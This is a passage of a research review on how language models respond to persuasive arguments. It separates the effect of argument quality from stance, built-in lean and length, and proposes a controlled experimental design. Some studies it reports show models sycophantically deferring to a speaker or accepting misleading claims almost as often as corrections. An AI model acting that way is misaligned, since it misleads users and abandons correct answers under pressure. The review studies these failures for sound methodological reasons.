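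In the most direct test, two copies of the same advocate argued against each other, and only one had seen the original arguments. The table shows the share of trials that copy won.

| Judge | GPT-4o as advocate (%) | GPT-5.1 as advocate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 68.0 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8 | 54.4 |

The better-informed copy won more often in all eight head-to-head trials. Because the same model wrote both arguments, neither a difference in general fluency nor a judge's preference for its own style is likely to explain this. Only one result, with GPT-4o arguing and DeepSeek-chat judging, is statistically significant on its own.

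Suttle and Lillis calculate that the probability of eight wins out of eight by chance is about 0.004. This assumes that the trials are independent, but the win rates are consistent with about 97 pairs of arguments for GPT-4o and 103 for GPT-5.1, apparently the same pairs for all four judges, so a lucky set of pairs would raise four results together. GPT-4o's overall win rate of 61 per cent is still about two standard errors above 50 if we count only its 97 pairs, while GPT-5.1's rate of 54 per cent is less than one standard error above 50. One plausible reason for GPT-5.1's lower rate is that it could already produce most of the points that the real lawyers made.

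The original arguments may have helped because they gave the advocate better points and an indication of what the other side would probably say. They may also have made its submission longer or more specific.

In the main experiment, different models argued against each other, and the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 to over 90 per cent of trials, depending on the judge. If it won by making points that the weaker advocate had missed, giving every advocate the original arguments should have narrowed the gap. The overall differences between advocates shrank for 14 of the 20 judge set-ups, but never by a statistically significant amount. Suttle and Lillis distinguish an argument's content from its form, but they count logical structure as form, so some of the remaining gap may be due to better reasoning from the same points.

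They also compared jurisdictions, assuming that models know more American law than Irish law and so can better judge the substance of American arguments. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the choice of advocate did matter more in the American cases than in the Irish ones. But there were only five cases from each jurisdiction, so the difference could be due to the particular cases rather than the jurisdiction.

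### A model that any argument can move

A judge can respond strongly to arguments without distinguishing good ones from bad. GPT-5 nano, set to minimal reasoning, changed its initial verdict in 82 per cent of trials after reading a single argument against it. When it was given both sides, the choice of advocate affected it less than it affected any other judge. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, its verdict reversed in 58 per cent of trials. These results fit a model that accepts almost any argument presented alone and chooses more or less arbitrarily between two.

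Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, changed its verdict in only 7 per cent of trials after one opposing argument, and swapping the order reversed 11 per cent of its verdicts. A large opinion shift after a one-sided message is therefore poor evidence that a model weighs reasons, because a worse message might have shifted its opinion just as much.

The number of points in an argument can also be mistaken for its quality. Qwen3 8B, with reasoning on, sided with the advocate who made more points in 58.8 per cent of trials, whereas Gemini 3 Pro, at its lower reasoning setting, did so in 42.6 per cent. At least one of the models was probably giving the number too much weight, unless extra points made the case stronger for one model and weaker for the other.

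### Replacing the arguments with irrelevant ones

Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested the effect of argument content by replacing whole sets of arguments. The experiment used 30 controversial questions about history, politics and religion, each with three to seven one-sentence arguments for the same viewpoint. The five models tested were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-120B.

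The prompt format varied in three ways. Some prompts asked for "yes" or "no", others for "I agree" or "I disagree". Some asked an open question, while others stated the viewpoint and asked the model to confirm it. The arguments came either as one paragraph or as a dialogue written as if the model had already accepted each one. Each model answered every question 50 times per format, and its most common answer counted as its position.

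Without arguments, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the chosen viewpoint on 10.0 per cent of the direct yes-or-no questions. When it was given the arguments in a paragraph, this rose to 43.3 per cent. A return to the model's default opinion can't explain the increase, because it had initially taken the opposite side on 90 per cent of the questions.

Cisneros-Velarde then gave the models arguments written for a different question, on either a similar or a different subject. In the same format, Llama's support fell by 36.7 points with both kinds, to slightly below where it had started. This is good evidence that the model wasn't just responding to several sentences of confident prose.

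In the dialogue format, the arguments raised Gemma's agreement by 46.7 points when the prompt asked it to confirm a viewpoint after the supposed agreements. Replacing the arguments removed only 33 to 40 of those points, so some of Gemma's agreement may have come from a record of having said "I agree" several times.

Cisneros-Velarde attributes the effect mostly to the content of the arguments, not to sycophancy. The evidence for the role of content is stronger than the evidence against sycophancy. An argument for a carbon tax reveals the speaker's position on carbon taxes, while an argument about a medieval war doesn't. Replacing the first with the second therefore removes both the reason to support the tax and the sign that the speaker supports it, so a model that only deferred to the speaker would show the same drop.

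The replacement also tests relevance instead of strength. The bad carbon-tax argument above would be a better substitute because it keeps the same topic and stance. The number of arguments, a possible rough measure of strength, had no consistent effect.

### Reasons compared with bare assertions

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) included the stance-only messages missing from that experiment. Its test, DuET-PD, uses exam questions from MMLU-Pro and multiple-choice questions about safe behaviour. After answering a question, the model received three messages meant to mislead it if it was right or correct it if it was wrong.

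Every message began by stating that a particular answer was correct. One version contained only that statement, while the others added an appeal to logic, evidence, experts, institutions or emotion. GPT-4o-mini usually wrote the appeals. The table gives the share of answers that changed between right and wrong after three messages.

| What followed the stated answer | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini: corrected (%) | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini: misled (%) | Seven small open models: corrected (%) | Seven small open models: misled (%) |
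|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.1 | 32.2 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| Logical appeal | 85.4 | 40.3 | 83.7 | 73.4 |
| Evidence | 85.8 | 40.9 | 82.7 | 74.0 |
| Institutional endorsement | 84.2 | 40.2 | 83.4 | 76.0 |
| Expert endorsement | 82.0 | 38.3 | 83.5 | 74.6 |
| Positive emotion | 79.6 | 34.1 | 79.5 | 65.8 |
| Negative emotion | 80.9 | 34.7 | 81.2 | 65.9 |

Adding reasons to a bare assertion made it no more persuasive to the small models, which had between 7 and 9 billion weights. These models changed their answers so often after a bare assertion that there was little room for an increase, but emotional appeals made the misleading messages about 10 points less effective. For the two GPT models, adding evidence made the messages about 8 points more effective.

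The evidence messages were also about 5 to 7 points more effective than the emotional ones in the GPT models. Both kinds came mainly from the same writer, so general fluency is unlikely to explain the whole benefit. But institutional endorsements worked about as well as logic, so the models may have responded more to signs of credibility than to the reasoning. A bare assertion also misled the GPT models about four fifths as often as one with evidence.

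### True cases and false ones

A model that weighs arguments well should accept corrections more often than false claims. GPT-4o did so on the exam questions, changing 85.3 per cent of its wrong answers after corrective messages and 51.1 per cent of its right answers after misleading ones. (The paper's abstract gives GPT-4o's accuracy under misleading persuasion as 27.32 per cent, which is lower than the share of right answers it kept because it counts all the questions, including the many it had first got wrong.) Llama 3.1 8B accepted both kinds of message at nearly the same rate, 98.7 per cent for corrections and 96.7 per cent for misleading messages. On the safety questions, Llama accepted misleading messages more often than corrections, at 94.2 per cent compared with 71.7 per cent.

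The comparison is less reliable than it looks because the corrective and misleading messages were about different questions. A model is probably less certain about questions it gets wrong, and therefore easier to persuade on them, whichever answer the message supports. A fairer test would take a question the model got wrong and argue for the right answer in one conversation and a different wrong answer in another.

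In the GPT models, whether evidence was more effective when it supported the truth depends on how the effect is measured. Evidence added 7.7 percentage points to the success rate of corrective messages and 8.7 to that of misleading ones, so it seems to have helped false cases slightly more. But bare assertions had already corrected most wrong answers. Of the answers they left unchanged, evidence changed 35 per cent of the wrong ones and 13 per cent of the right ones, so by this measure it was nearly three times as effective when it supported the truth. It is hard to say which measure is fairer, because the two kinds of message were tested on different sets of questions.

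A model that reliably separates true claims from false ones may still not be weighing the arguments. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on trivia dialogues, rewarding them for accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. On a test that mixed correct and wrong answers, the average accuracy of three models rose from 48.9 to 63.9 per cent.

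Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that whether a trained model changed its answer depended mainly on how plausible it found each answer. It tended to switch if it gave its own answer a low probability and the suggested one a high probability. This is a sensible way to answer trivia questions, but it may make little use of the reasons the other speaker gives. It also helps little on political questions, where the answer a model finds most plausible may just reflect its lean.

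### Strong and weak cases written for people

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four political experiments on people. One of these, by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), varied the strength of arguments about oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill for people who had come to the United States as children without legal status. Participants read cases for and against, in all four combinations of strong and weak, and some also learned where the two main parties stood. They then rated the arguments and gave their own opinion, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

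If a model recognises strong arguments, its rating of the case for a policy minus its rating of the case against should be highest when the case for is strong and the case against is weak. On drilling, o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 showed at least part of this pattern. On the DREAM Act, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did. Pate and colleagues conclude that the models can't accurately assess the strength of arguments.

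They also compared the models' ratings with people's and found at best moderate correlations. This result counts less against the models because the people were Democrats, and their party's position had influenced some of their ratings. A model that judged only the arguments would also disagree with them.

Another result seems to show that the models' opinions follow the arguments they rate as stronger. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of conditions that two lists rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The tau between a model's ratings of the arguments and its opinions ranged from 0.38 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for Mistral Small 4, compared with 0.79 for people.

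A lean could produce much of this correlation. The experiment had 12 conditions with arguments on each topic, and the calculation appears to combine them. Suppose a model supports the DREAM Act and opposes drilling, and always rates the arguments on its own side more highly. Otherwise, its ratings and opinions vary at random. Of the 276 possible pairs of conditions, 144 contain one condition from each topic, and the two lists will rank all of these in the same order. If the other 132 pairs split evenly,

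tau = 144 / 276 ≈ 0.52.

GPT-4o mini scored 0.53. Calculating tau separately for each topic would remove this problem and show whether the higher scores of models such as Mistral Small 4 reflect a real response to argument strength.

### Replies that changed a person's mind

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (August 2026) is the largest comparison with human readers. It uses discussions from r/ChangeMyView, where people who post an opinion award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The study matched each of 3,016 replies that earned a delta with a reply to the same post that did not. Eight models played the original poster, read one reply at a time and decided whether it had changed their view.

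Both replies in a pair challenge the same post, so a model's lean on the topic, or a habit of deferring to whoever is speaking, should affect its response to both in the same way. If the model accepts the successful replies more often than the others, the difference must come from the writing or the argument.

The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

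Half the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement with the human verdict is 50 per cent. GPT-5.5 had the highest agreement, at 58.9 per cent (kappa 0.178), and GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, at 54.0 per cent (kappa 0.079). With this even split, kappa also equals the difference between a model's acceptance rates for successful and unsuccessful replies, so GPT-5.5 accepted successful replies 17.8 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones, and GPT-4o-mini 7.9 points more often.

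This conventionally counts as only slight agreement. Another person might have agreed with the human verdicts about as little, because each verdict came from a single reader with their own background. The two law graduates had a kappa of 0.12 with each other, though on a different task. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them did with the human readers, which suggests that they share ways of judging arguments.

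Successful and unsuccessful replies also differed in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Longer replies did better with both people and models, and the study didn't match the paired replies on length. People were more likely to accept replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post's, whereas models preferred replies with similar vocabulary. Bullet points and other formatting helped with models, and the estimated effect on people was similar. Part of the gap between successful and unsuccessful replies may therefore come from their length and style.

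In a second condition, the models acted as outside observers and predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight answered yes less often than when they played the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered yes to 84 per cent of successful replies and 75 per cent of unsuccessful ones as the poster, but to 24 and 17 per cent as an observer.

The first-person role thus made this model concede far more often but hardly changed its ability to tell the replies apart. The study links the higher rate of concession to sycophancy, since the model in the first-person role faces the argument directly. The gap may also arise because an observer can reasonably expect most replies on the forum to fail. Either way, asking a model whether an argument has changed "its" mind can produce a high rate of persuasion even when argument quality makes little difference.

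### When the persuader, target and judge share a lean

Many experiments use models to write the arguments, respond to them and rate them. If the models share a built-in lean, it can cause errors at each stage.

A persuader that leans towards a carbon tax may argue better for it than against it. A target that responds only to reasons can then seem to lean towards the tax, as can happen with Brockers and colleagues' equation.

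Having another model rate the arguments can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose both cases deserve 6 out of 10, but the target does lean towards the tax, so it moves by +0.8 points after the case for and only −0.4 after the case against. A judge with the same lean rates the case for at 8 and the case against at 4. The target then appears to move by 0.1 points per point of quality in both directions, so the results no longer show its lean.

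Using models from different companies only partly solves this, given how much the models in the r/ChangeMyView study agreed with one another. In DuET-PD, GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the appeals and was also one of the targets. Suttle and Lillis used GPT-5.1 as both advocate and judge. Every judge they tested, including those from other companies, found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, so a judge's preference for its own writing can't fully explain the result. But neither law graduate ranked GPT-4o last, which suggests that the models shared a standard that the graduates didn't.

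Human-written arguments remove the persuader model's lean, but people may also argue one side better than the other. A major strength of the r/ChangeMyView pairs is that they avoid this problem by comparing two arguments for the same side. The head-to-head legal trials also avoid it if the better-informed copy was randomly assigned to a party, as it was in the main experiment. Any advantage for one party would then help that copy in some trials and hurt it in others.

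### How much of the effect is content?

These experiments give good reason to think that content can change a model's answer. Irrelevant arguments had much less effect than relevant ones in Cisneros-Velarde's experiment, and GPT-4o won more cases with better material even though its general writing ability was the same. The evidence that content matters more than stance is much weaker. In DuET-PD, a bare assertion accounted for most of the changes in the GPT models and all of them in the small open models.

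For contested opinions, the gap of 8 to 18 percentage points between successful and unsuccessful Reddit replies is probably the most useful estimate, because stance and topic were the same within each pair. But it reflects everything that made the successful replies work, including their length. None of these experiments uses pairs like the two carbon-tax sentences, where a sound argument and an unsound one roughly match in stance, length, tone and source. Without such pairs, it is hard to tell whether a model follows good reasoning or text that resembles it.

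## What experiment would tell persuasion from lean?

An experimenter could separate most of the rival causes by giving copies of the same target model different messages, changing one feature at a time. The design proposed below combines controls from existing studies, none of which used them all.

### The messages

Suppose the topic is again a carbon tax, which the target rates from −2 to +2. The experimenter measures the target's opinion, adds one prepared message to the conversation, and measures the opinion again. A random draw decides which message each conversation gets:

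- No message. The target only rates the tax a second time.
- Neutral text, which explains how carbon taxes work and recommends nothing.
- A stance-only message, such as "I strongly support a carbon tax", followed by neutral text to make up the length.
- A weak argument. It opens with the same sentence and continues with reasons that don't support it.
- A strong argument, which opens with the same sentence and continues with good reasons.

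The stance-only message, the weak argument and the strong argument each have a version for the tax and a version against it, which brings the total to eight conditions. Half the conversations use the statement "A carbon tax is a good idea" and half use its opposite. The target starts from its default opinion or from an assigned opinion of −1 or +1. That gives 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 combinations for each target and topic. Several models, and ideally some people, write the messages in advance so that every target reads the same ones.

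The messages should be the same length because length alone can matter. Geng and colleagues had four models read extracts from a conservative book, ranging from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and longer extracts generally changed more answers.

Neutral text is hard to write because a sentence can take a side without giving an argument. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a study of human readers, gave its control group single sentences such as "The US should ban fossil fuels to combat climate change." A model that defers might move towards that side, so this example would be a stance-only message in this design.

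Even a text that takes no side can shift opinions in ways the experimenter didn't foresee, as Zheng's group found with working from home. In *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Porter and Velez (2021) recommend averaging over many control texts when nobody knows which side effects the control has to match. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 5,000 of them. An experimenter could do the same with a current model and then check that none of the texts takes a side.

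The table shows which control addresses each rival cause, and a study that has used something similar.

| Rival cause | Control | What would reveal it | Similar control in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in lean | Both sides, no message, assigned opinions | A similar shift whichever side the target hears, and with no message | Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues |
| Deference to the speaker | Stance-only message | A shift towards a position that comes without reasons | Tan and colleagues |
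| Agreement bias | Both wordings | Rising agreement with a statement and with its opposite | Brockers and colleagues |
| Exposure to the topic | Neutral text | A different shift from the one with no message | Zheng and colleagues |
| Confident prose | Weak argument | Weak arguments that work as well as strong ones | Pate and colleagues |
| A habit of moderation | Assigned opinions on both sides | Movement towards the midpoint instead of the default | Brockers and colleagues |
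| Anchoring on the first opinion | Target speaks first in half the runs | Less movement when the target has spoken first | Brockers and colleagues |
| The persuader's own lean | Several writers | Results that depend on who wrote the messages | *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* |
| Chance | Repeated runs with no message | Answers that change with no message | Rennard and colleagues |

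### Splitting the shift in two

Let P be the average shift after the case for the tax and C the average shift after the case against it. Suppose that each shift is the sum of two parts. The common pull, B, moves the target by the same amount whichever side it hears. Responsiveness, R, moves it towards the side argued. Then

P = B + R

C = B − R.

Adding the two equations removes R, and subtracting the second from the first removes B:

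common pull: B = (P + C)/2

responsiveness: R = (P − C)/2.

Take a target with an assigned opinion of −1 and these invented results:

| Message | P | C | Common pull | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | +1.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Weak argument | +1.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Stance-only message | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the strong case for the tax, the target moves from −1 to +0.4, but only 0.3 of that 1.4-point shift is persuasion by argument in the strict sense. That 0.3 comes from replacing weak reasons with better ones. The common pull accounts for 0.5, the speaker's stated stance for another 0.5, and adding weak reasons for 0.1. An experimenter who tested only the strong case might credit the argument with the whole shift.

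If the target only deferred, its responsiveness would be the same in all three rows, and if only its lean mattered, its responsiveness would be zero in all three. The 0.5 that comes from stance may not all be deference, so the experimenter would need to vary the source to find out how much of it depends on who is speaking.

### Checking the common pull

The formula gives a common pull of 0.5 but doesn't show where it comes from. If the target drifts by 0.5 on its own, it should also move by +0.5 when it receives no message. If it doesn't, the neutral text helps to interpret the result.

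| Shift with no message | Shift after neutral text | Likely source of the common pull |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | The target drifts without reading anything |
| 0 | +0.5 | Reading about the topic prompts the drift |
| 0 | 0 | Messages for the tax move the target more than messages against it |

Two kinds of target could produce the stance-only results of +1.0 and 0.0. The first drifts up by 0.5 and also moves 0.5 towards whoever is speaking. The second never drifts, but it moves 1.0 towards speakers who support the tax and doesn't respond to speakers who oppose it. With no message, only the first target would move, by 0.5.

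A drift with no message still isn't proof of a lean, because the target may be drifting towards agreement or towards the middle of the scale. Averaging over the two wordings largely removes agreement bias. Comparing starting opinions helps distinguish a lean from a tendency towards the middle. If the target's default is +1, a lean should move it up from −1 and leave it at +1, while a tendency towards the middle should move it towards 0 from both. The design also includes the agreeing partner discussed earlier, since some targets assigned −1 hear the case against the tax.

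### The same calculation on published results

The climate debates run by Siahkamari and colleagues come close to this design, with Opponents on both sides and neutral ones. Across the four model pairings, Discussants who faced an Opponent assigned to human causes went from 5.28 to 5.02 on the scale from 0 to 6, so P is −0.26. Those who faced an Opponent assigned to natural causes went from 5.33 to 4.81, so C is −0.52. Then

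common pull: (−0.26 − 0.52)/2 = −0.39

responsiveness: (−0.26 + 0.52)/2 = 0.13.

On average, the Discussants drifted towards natural causes whichever side they heard. With a neutral Opponent they moved by −0.45, close to the common pull. The study's confidence intervals suggest that the standard error of the responsiveness is about 0.1, so which side the Opponent argued may have made no difference.

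This doesn't show that the Discussants would ignore a firm opponent. The Opponents assigned to natural causes drifted too, from 2.59 to 3.89, ending on the human-causes side of the scale. The Discussants also started less than a point from the top, so their scores had little room to rise when they heard the case for human causes. And the averages combine Luna, which barely moved as a Discussant, with Gemini, which moved a lot.

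Political scientists have long used the same design on people. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, showed 1,170 people two videos each about the minimum wage. Participants saw two videos in favour of raising it, two against, or one of each, while a control group saw videos about the dry details of state minimum-wage laws. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support afterwards was 4.77 with two videos against, 5.34 in the control group and 5.59 with two in favour.

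Relative to the control group, P is +0.25 and C is −0.57, so responsiveness is 0.41 (standard error about 0.10) and the common pull is −0.16 (standard error about 0.20). These viewers clearly followed the side they heard, and there is no good evidence of a pull in either direction beyond the effect of the control videos. The common pull is less certain because it depends on the control group, which had only 93 people. Responsiveness is half the difference between 5.59 and 4.77, so it doesn't depend on the control group.

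Random assignment gives every group the same expected starting opinion, so an experimenter can estimate responsiveness from final opinions alone. The experimenter can then skip the opening question in some runs, in case stating an opinion makes the target defend it.

The same people also said how high the minimum wage should be. Their answers averaged $10.93 after two videos in favour, $8.67 after two against and $9.23 in the control group. This gives a responsiveness of $1.13 and a common pull of +$0.57. Guess and Coppock warn that some of the persuasive videos mentioned specific wages, which may have anchored the answers. The common pull here could be chance, but a control text that matches the messages in topic and length can still miss this kind of side effect if it contains no numbers.

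### When the scale runs out

Suppose the pulls in the invented example act on a target that starts at +1. The strong case for the tax would raise it by 1.4, but the scale stops at +2, so P is only +1.0. The formulas now give a common pull of 0.3 and a responsiveness of 0.7, instead of 0.5 and 0.9. The ceiling reduces the weak argument's effect by only 0.1, so its responsiveness falls from 0.6 to 0.55. The benefit of better reasons therefore appears to be 0.15, half its real size.

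The simplest remedy is to choose topics and starting opinions that leave room for opinions to move in either direction. Assigned opinions of −1 and +1 are therefore better than −2 and +2, and a finer scale with more extreme end points would also help.

Another remedy is to ask the model for a probability, or calculate one from its output, and apply the formulas to the log odds, which have no upper or lower limit. The two imaginary assistants described earlier tripled the odds of a claim or divided them by three, one starting at 60 per cent and the other at 90. In percentage points, their responsiveness is about 24 and 11. In log odds, it is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 for both, and the common pull is zero. The drawback is that near 0 and 1, a tiny change in probability, such as from 0.998 to 0.999, becomes a large change in log odds. Publishing the results on both scales would show whether a conclusion depends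 on the choice of scale.

### When one side has better arguments

Better arguments on one side can look like a lean, as they can in Brockers and colleagues' equation. Comparing the rows of the results helps detect this, because stance-only messages contain no arguments. Suppose the strong arguments had given +1.6 and −0.2 instead of +1.4 and −0.4. Responsiveness would still be 0.9, but the common pull would be 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the stance-only messages. The extra 0.2 would suggest that the arguments for the tax were stronger, or that the target gave them more weight.

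Asking a model to rate the arguments first works poorly if that model shares the target's lean. Guess and Coppock's study of capital punishment suggests a better method. Participants read two invented research reports, each comparing either neighbouring states or crime rates before and after states adopted the death penalty. The experimenters kept the methods the same and changed the findings, so that capital punishment appeared to reduce crime, increase it, or have no clear effect. The arguments on both sides therefore rested on equally good research, and the inconclusive version could serve as the neutral text.

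An experimenter could do the same with a report on whether a carbon tax reduced emissions. They could weaken the argument without changing its side by keeping the report's conclusion but having it compare two regions that differed in many other ways. A model might detect that the study doesn't exist, so the experimenter should ask a separate copy whether it recognises the report. The method works better for claims about effects than for claims about values, such as whether a carbon tax is fair.

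### When the effects don't add up

The formulas assume that the common pull and the responsiveness operate independently. But an argument may prompt a target to return to its default, as in the example of a carbon-tax opponent that gives up at the first decent objection. Suppose this target moves by +1.4 after the case for the tax and doesn't move after the case against it or with no message. The formulas give a common pull of 0.7 and a responsiveness of 0.7. Neither number measures a separate cause, because the target moves only when it gets an argument for its default position.

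The problem shows up in the no-message condition, where the target stays at −1 although the formula predicts a rise of 0.7. In that case the experimenter should report the three shifts separately and say that the lean and the argument worked together.

Another check is a mixed condition, in which the target reads one message for and one against. If the effects of messages add up, the average opinion in this condition should be halfway between the averages after two messages for and two against. In the minimum-wage study, the halfway point was 5.18, and people who saw one video on each side averaged 5.01, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With models, half the mixed conversations should put the case against first, since some targets give more weight to whatever they read last.

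### When the lean changes how the target weighs arguments

A lean can also make a target accept one side's arguments more readily. *Confronting Core Issues* cites a study by Taber and Lodge (2006) in which people who read a balanced set of arguments ended up with stronger opinions instead of more moderate ones. A model that weighed arguments this way would move further after reading the case for its own side than after the case for the other side. The formulas would count this difference as a common pull, just as they do when one side has better arguments.

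Comparing strong and weak arguments separately on each side gives a first indication. In the invented example, strong arguments add 0.3 points on each side (from +1.1 to +1.4 for the tax and from −0.1 to −0.4 against it), so the target gives quality the same weight on both. If they added 0.5 on one side and 0.1 on the other, either the target would be weighing quality unequally or the arguments would have improved more on one side.

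An experimenter can tell persuasion from lean by giving the same messages to target models with opposite leans. Further training can produce such targets, as when Brockers and colleagues trained versions of Mixtral on climate messages. If one side's messages are more persuasive, both targets should favour that side, but if the lean is responsible, each should favour the side it already leans toward.

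Guess and Coppock made this comparison with people, analyzing supporters and opponents of capital punishment separately. The table shows the estimated change in their belief that capital punishment reduces crime, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with people who read one report on each side.

| Group | Two reports that it reduces crime | Two reports that it increases crime | Common pull | Responsiveness |
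|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | +0.24 | −0.72 | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| Opponents | +0.62 | −0.40 | +0.11 | 0.51 |

Both groups responded to the evidence about equally, and each seems to have moved further when the evidence went against its own view, which is the opposite of what we would expect from biased weighing. People may learn less from a report that supports their existing view, and they have less room to move in that direction. The estimates are uncertain, with standard errors of around 0.2 for each shift, but they show why we can't attribute an asymmetry between P and C to bias without checking how it varies with the starting opinion.

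### Running the conversations

Every run should start with a fresh context, since even a model's own earlier answers can influence it. The experimenter should ask the target for its rating in a separate request that includes the conversation so far, and should keep the answer out of the log, as in Brockers and colleagues' dialogues.

The experimenter should also check that each message takes the intended stance. In *Stance Drift* (2026), a model writes an argument for an assigned stance, and a second call to the same model, which sees only the statement and the argument, rates the argument's stance on a five-point scale. A message meant to strongly oppose the tax would be rewritten if it were rated as mild opposition. Using a different model as the rater would be safer, because a writer and rater with the same lean could miss the same problem.

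An experimenter can give both sides' arguments to copies of the same model, a comparison that is difficult with people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots tried to turn supporters of a policy against it and opponents in favour of it. The two sides' arguments therefore went to different people, and according to the study, a difference between sides could come from the audience as well as from the chatbot.

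*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out six conditions for simulations of social behaviour with language models: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. Its September 2026 version reviews 576 studies against them. Minimal control and unawareness matter most for persuasion. Minimal control means that the instructions shouldn't dictate the result, for example by telling a target to be stubborn. Unawareness means that the models shouldn't be able to tell what the experiment is about. Among studies of persuasion and debate, 5.9 per cent met the condition of minimal control and 23.5 per cent met that of unawareness, apparently one and four studies out of 17.

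The review tested whether models were unaware of what a study was for by giving six recent models each study's instructions and asking them to infer its purpose. They were right in 65.2 per cent of cases. The models could therefore work out the purpose when asked, but they might not do so during the experiment, or might not answer differently if they did. A target that did guess might try to cooperate by moving towards any speaker's view. That would raise responsiveness to stance-only messages, weak arguments and strong arguments by roughly similar amounts, so it should distort the differences between them less than the totals. Each target sees only one kind of message, which makes it harder to guess that the experiment is about the quality of the argument.

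Interaction is harder to fit into the design. *The PIMMUR Principles* calls for agents to respond to one another's specific actions, but a prepared message can't answer the target's objections. A live persuader can, but it may also drift, as the natural-causes Opponents did. It would be reasonable to start with prepared messages to test whether reasons have an effect, then run live debates to see whether the effect survives.

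The target's actions would be a useful second measure alongside its stated answers. Geng's group asked models to choose between tools whose use implied a position. After debates, GPT-5 changed 40.6 per cent of its choices and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40.0 per cent, although GPT-5 had changed more than twice as many of its stated answers as Claude. Some of these changes will be chance, but the two measures don't always change together, and a model that agrees only out of politeness might not act on its stated answer.

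### How many conversations

The main comparison is between the responsiveness to strong arguments and to weak ones:

D = [(P strong − C strong) − (P weak − C weak)]/2.

The experimenter should register this comparison before collecting data, because with 48 combinations some differences will look significant by chance. Three others are also worth registering: weak arguments compared with stance-only messages, the effect of stance-only messages compared with zero, and the common pull compared with the shift when there is no message. Guess and Coppock registered two of their three experiments in advance and marked an analysis they added later.

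Each of the four averages in D has a variance of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the shifts and n is the number of conversations behind the average. The four variances add up to 4σ²/n, and halving the total divides this by four, so the standard error of D is σ/√n. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size D at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the experimenter needs

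n ≈ 7.84 × σ²/D².

With σ = 1 and D = 0.3, each average needs about 87 conversations, split between the two wordings. Eight message conditions and three starting opinions give 24 averages, or about 2,100 conversations for each target. Detecting the 0.1 points that weak reasons add to a bare stance would take nine times as many. For comparison, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* planned for 731 human readers in five groups, or about 146 per group, to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a fairly small effect.

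The right value of σ depends heavily on the target. The confidence intervals in Siahkamari and colleagues imply standard deviations of about 0.4 points for Luna debating Gemini and 2.4 for Gemini in either pairing. On the shorter scale used here, those are about 0.3 and 1.6, which would require roughly 7 and 225 conversations per average. Luna's figure is probably too low, because a model that starts near the top of the scale has little room to vary. A small trial run with the actual targets would give a better estimate. Making the no-message group larger than the others would also be sensible, since every check on the common pull depends on it.

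A conversation should count as one observation, however many ratings it contains. Siahkamari's group collected 19,200 messages but analysed them as 480 debates. Each Discussant gave 20 ratings during a debate, and treating those ratings as independent could have made the standard errors about four and a half times too small.

The experimenter also needs many different messages, because running one strong argument a thousand times measures that argument precisely but gives little information about strong arguments in general. Suppose that a tenth of the variance in shifts comes from which message the target read. Detecting a difference of 0.3 with the same reliability still takes 87 conversations per average if each conversation uses a different message. It takes about 110 with 30 messages and about 600 with ten. With eight or fewer, no number of repeats would be enough.
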